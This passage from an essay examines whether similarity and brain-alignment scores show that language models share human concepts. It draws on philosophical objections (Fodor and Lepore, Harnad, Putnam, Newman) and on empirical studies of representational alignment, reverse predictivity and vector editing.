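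In *Large language models converge toward human-like concept organization*, Christiansen, Gammelgaard and Søgaard (2023) fitted a map from models' word vectors to vectors derived from Wikidata, a large database of facts, and tested it on 4,000 other words. With the best model, the right word was among the 50 nearest candidates over 60% of the time, compared with 1.25% for guessing. Larger models generally did better. They concluded that language models partly understand language. This follows only if understanding consists in having the right relations among concepts, and the experiment can't establish that it does.

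### What structure leaves out

Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, replied that Laakso and Cottrell had solved a different problem. The axes of a network's space are its units, but the content of a concept depends on what the axes represent. Suppose two people place rocks at the same point on scales of hardness, colour and weight. One has no other scales, while the other also has a scale for how alive things are and thinks rocks are more alive than turtles. Their concepts of a rock match on every scale they share, but we would hesitate to call the concepts similar.

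Fodor and Lepore also asked what gives the axes their meaning. Churchland answered that the redness axis represents red because of its causal connection with red things. But then the concept of a dog could get its content from a causal connection with dogs, and its position in the space would not be needed to explain that content.

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad similarly argued that some symbols must connect to things through perception. Otherwise, understanding symbols would be like trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese, where every definition leads only to more symbols. In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that taps the cable between two islands and learns to imitate the islanders' messages. When an islander is chased by a bear and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus doesn't know what she means. Current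 chatbots can give sensible advice about sticks and bears, so the story no longer holds as a prediction about performance. But their success doesn't refute the claim that form alone doesn't supply meaning, because that claim was never only about performance.

Weak agreement on ratings of movement is roughly what we would expect on Harnad's view. But people often refer to things they have never perceived or could not recognise. Hilary Putnam said in the 1970s that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, and that his ideas of the two trees were the same. His word "elm" still referred to elms, because he belonged to a community where others could tell the difference. The example supports Fodor and Lepore, since nothing in the structure of Putnam's ideas determined which tree he meant. It also weakens the demand for perceptual contact. Whether a model trained on a community's writing belongs to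 that community in the relevant sense is a philosophical question, and I doubt that we could answer it with any similarity score.

### Similar scores from different mechanisms

Many psychologists are less interested in reference than in whether a model works the way a mind does. In *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, Guest and Martin (2023) argue that the usual reasoning about this is a fallacy, because it infers that a model does what people do from the fact that it correlates with human data. A model that does what people do should correlate with their data, but a model that works differently could also correlate with it.

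Guest and Martin illustrate this with two clocks that have identical faces, one clockwork and one digital. The two agree all day, but opening the digital one teaches nothing about springs and gears. They also point out that researchers apply the reasoning selectively. When changes too small for people to notice make a network label a picture of a panda as a gibbon, researchers tend to suggest improving the network and seldom conclude that it was never brain-like.

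In an experiment similar to the two-clocks example, Dujmović and colleagues trained image-recognition networks on photographs with one added pixel, whose position indicated the category. Pixels for living things were closer to each other than to those for objects, and pixels for faces were closer to each other than to those for bodies. The networks learned to rely on the pixel and failed without it. Yet their RSA scores against recordings from human visual cortex were as high as those of normally trained networks. When the pixel positions were random, the scores fell. Churchland could accept this result, since the networks shared the human arrangement of categories even though they had nothing resembling human vision.

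Such shortcuts also affect real benchmarks. Malhotra and Bowers (2024), in *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, used networks to predict the activity of neurons in monkeys looking at objects on random backgrounds, a benchmark meant to measure object recognition. When the network's input showed the same object in the same pose on a different background, the variance it explained fell by more than half.

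The obvious reply to Guest and Martin is that scientists seldom deduce anything from data, and evidence can support a hypothesis without proving it. *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis* (Golan, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) adds that networks are a language for expressing many hypotheses, so one network's failure needn't count against the others.

A high score is stronger evidence that a model organises objects by a human-like process when other processes would rarely produce that score. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the model uses a human-like process, and that such a process would score highly 90% of the time. If other processes would score highly 80% of the time, a high score raises the chance of a human-like process to only 22%. If they would do so 10% of the time, it raises the chance to 69%. Vision seems closer to the first case. Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues found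 in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well* that, after training and fitting, nine networks of different designs all accurately predicted activity in a high-level region of human visual cortex.

### Text as a common cause

Human concepts shape the text that all language models learn from, so we have reason to expect high agreement scores even from models with different mechanisms. This is also why even static embeddings agree with people to some extent.

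The common cause is a good reason not to infer a shared mechanism, but it gives little reason to doubt shared structure. Children also get much of their knowledge from what other people say, and we don't think less of their concepts for that. Xu and colleagues conclude that models can learn a human-like structure without real-world reference, and the common cause explains how that could happen.

Agreement is evidence of a shared mechanism only if the training text doesn't readily explain it. Shared mistakes about geography don't meet this standard, because the training text may contain them. Errors that people make without noticing or writing them down would be more informative. People make some errors of this kind when comparing numbers, and the evidence there is mostly against a shared mechanism.

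Another approach is to choose items for which the competing explanations predict different results. Researchers at Columbia University's Zuckerman Institute do this in vision by designing images that rival models interpret differently and showing them to people. A language study could use triplets for which static embeddings and a large model pick a different odd one out. If people consistently chose the same item as the large model, simple co-occurrence would no longer explain the agreement, although subtler patterns in the text still might.

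### Could the contents be swapped?

Laakso and Cottrell's measure is unaffected by rotation and reflection. An even circle of twelve months fits onto itself in 24 ways, counting mirror images, so we can't tell from the distances alone which point stands for January. The same problem arises for experience in the inverted-spectrum argument, which goes back to John Locke. Two people might agree on every comparison between colours even though one sees red where the other sees green.

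The mathematician Max Newman raised a more general problem in 1928, in response to Bertrand Russell's view that science reveals only the structure of the physical world. If we are free to choose the relation, we can give any collection with enough members any structure. So when we say that some relation among its members has that structure, we say little more than how many members there are.

Newman's problem arises in practice when a probe has enough weights to fit any ratings. Testing the probe on words it wasn't fitted to removes much of this flexibility, and so does fixing the relation in advance, as RSA does by using distances.

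Swapping the contents also requires a symmetric space, and human colour space isn't symmetric enough, since Kawakita and colleagues could match most colours between people and GPT-4 without labels. A full set of concepts should be even harder to rearrange. To swap red with green, one would also have to swap tomatoes with lettuce, and then swap all the foods that people eat with tomatoes. But pairs like Putnam's elm and beech may well be interchangeable in a model's space, as they are in many people's minds.

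Asymmetry therefore answers most of the worry about swapping, because it can single out the point that plays the role of red in people's colour space. It doesn't answer the worry about reference, since Fodor and Lepore would still ask what makes that point refer to red.

### Correlation is not transitive

It is tempting to reason that if a model matches the patterns in text, and those patterns match people's judgements, the model must match people. But suppose a model's similarities depend only on topic, people's depend only on appearance, and similarities in the text reflect both equally. With 1 for similar and −1 for dissimilar, four pairs might look like this:

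| Pair | Model (topic) | People (appearance) | Text (sum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lemon, lime | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Lemon, tea | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Lemon, tennis ball | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Lemon, lorry | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The text correlates at 0.71 with both the model and people, yet the correlation between the model and people is exactly zero. By the formula applied earlier to two similar models and people, if two of the correlations are 0.7, the third can be as low as −0.02, but if both are 0.9, the third must be at least 0.62.

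This objection applies only to studies that use a stand-in for people; most compare models with people directly. Christiansen and colleagues describe Wikidata as a record of collective, institutional knowledge. It links Cleopatra to Egypt, but it doesn't record how similar anyone thinks Cleopatra is to Nefertiti. A model could therefore match Wikidata closely but match people's own judgements much less well.

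### Human dimensions and the rest of the vector

CIELAB describes color in three dimensions, so a researcher who compares a model with it can find at most three. Finding them in a vector of 4,096 numbers doesn't show what the rest of the vector represents. The model may match people on every scale the researcher tested and differ on many others, including some that people have no name for.

Even fairly rich human structure can occupy a small part of a model's representation space. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2026) found that information about hierarchies such as Osaka, Japan, Eastern Asia and Asia occupied about 150 to 250 dimensions in models with 3,000 to 5,000. Some of the remaining dimensions are presumably used for grammar or for predicting the next word.

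Brain scores have the same limitation. *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (2026) separates a language model's vectors into features and sorts the features by type. Features related to meaning accounted for 88% of the variance in brain activity that the model explained. This result shows which features match the brain, but not how much of the model they make up.

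### The reverse test

Researchers can measure the unmatched part by reversing the regression and predicting the model from the brain. Sabine Muzellec and Kohitij Kar did this for vision in *Reverse Predictivity*, using recordings from macaque inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects. Models that explained about 50% of the variance in the neurons' responses often contained units that the neurons could not predict. Predictions between two monkeys' neurons were about equally good in both directions, so noisy recordings don't explain the asymmetry between models and neurons. York University's announcement of the study's publication, *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), adds that the parts of the models that matched the brain were also better at predicting human behaviour.

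Training can change the balance. Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026), in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, trained a vision model to concentrate its variation in fewer directions. The variance in the model that 168 recording sites in macaques could explain rose from 12% to 29%. A combined score for both directions rose from about 20% to 31%. With *F* for the forward score and *R* for the reverse one, the combined score is

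2*FR* / (*F* + *R*)

These figures imply that the forward score fell from roughly 60% to 33%. Rounding makes the 60% uncertain, but the loss seems larger than the "modest" reduction the paper describes. The model may also have become easier to predict only because it contained less information. A reverse score can rise when a model loses information that is absent from the brain, even if the two share no more than before.

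The number of dimensions also limits the reverse test. A linear regression from 66 human dimensions can reproduce at most 66 independent directions in a model. If the model had 200 directions with equal variance, the regression could explain at most 33% of the total. A reverse score therefore means little without a benchmark, and the natural one is how well people or animals predict each other. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) maps between a model and a brain in both directions, as one would between two animals. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) proposes that a model should pass only if its activity differs from a brain's no more than brains differ from each other. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) uses other people's brain responses as the reference and examines which dimensions of a person's responses a vision model recovers.

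One could use the 66 human dimensions, or a large set of feature norms, to predict each number in a language model's vectors for the THINGS objects. I would expect a low score, which would be easy to misread because the unexplained part could reflect either alien concepts or grammar. Human brains also do much besides representing concepts. A useful follow-up would be to check whether the unexplained part distinguishes objects consistently across contexts and whether changing it alters the model's answers about those objects.

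### New cases and interventions

Sakata and colleagues tested both generalisation and the effect of changing a model's vectors. They estimated how each model gets from a thing to its category, using places in Europe, the Americas and Oceania, and tested the result on Asia and Africa. They did the same for people, organisations, organisms and research topics, keeping only items that the model already classified correctly when asked. They then edited the vectors. In the prompt "Paris is part of", for example, they would subtract a direction for being part of France, add one for Germany, and check whether "Germany" became more probable than "France". These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

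| Domain | Right category identified | Successful edits |
|---|---|---|
| Places | 68% | 67% |
| People | 89% | 65% |
| Organisations | 93% | 57% |
| Organisms | 72% | 57% |
| Research topics | 52% | 35% |

The edits turned Hank Aaron from a baseball player into a soccer player, but LeBron James remained a basketball player. Directions made by averaging the vectors of a category's members worked far less often, in 5% to 42% of cases.

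This is better evidence than a similarity score, but an edit counted as a success if the new category became more probable than the old one, even if a third answer was more probable than both. The test also measures only the category that the edit targeted. If the model had anything like a person's concept of a city, an edit that moves Paris to Germany should also change its answers about which language people speak there and who governs them. An edit that changed only the targeted answer would look more like a change in word choice than a change in a concept.

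People's concepts also shift with context, as do models' vectors. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, measured how the vectors of about 1,000 words moved when a prompt asked the model to think about, for example, a thing's sensory properties instead of just the thing. To predict how a new word would move in one model, they averaged the movements of other words in that model, giving more weight to words that moved similarly to the new word in a second model. The predictions were significantly better than chance, so the models share some of the ways context changes a concept.

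The study compared models only with each other, but the weights could come from people. Researchers could ask participants to judge the same objects by appearance and then by use, and record how each object's similarity to the others changes. If those changes predicted how a model's vectors move for objects left out of the fitting, the model and people would agree on how similarities change with the question, which a single fixed map of similarities can't capture.
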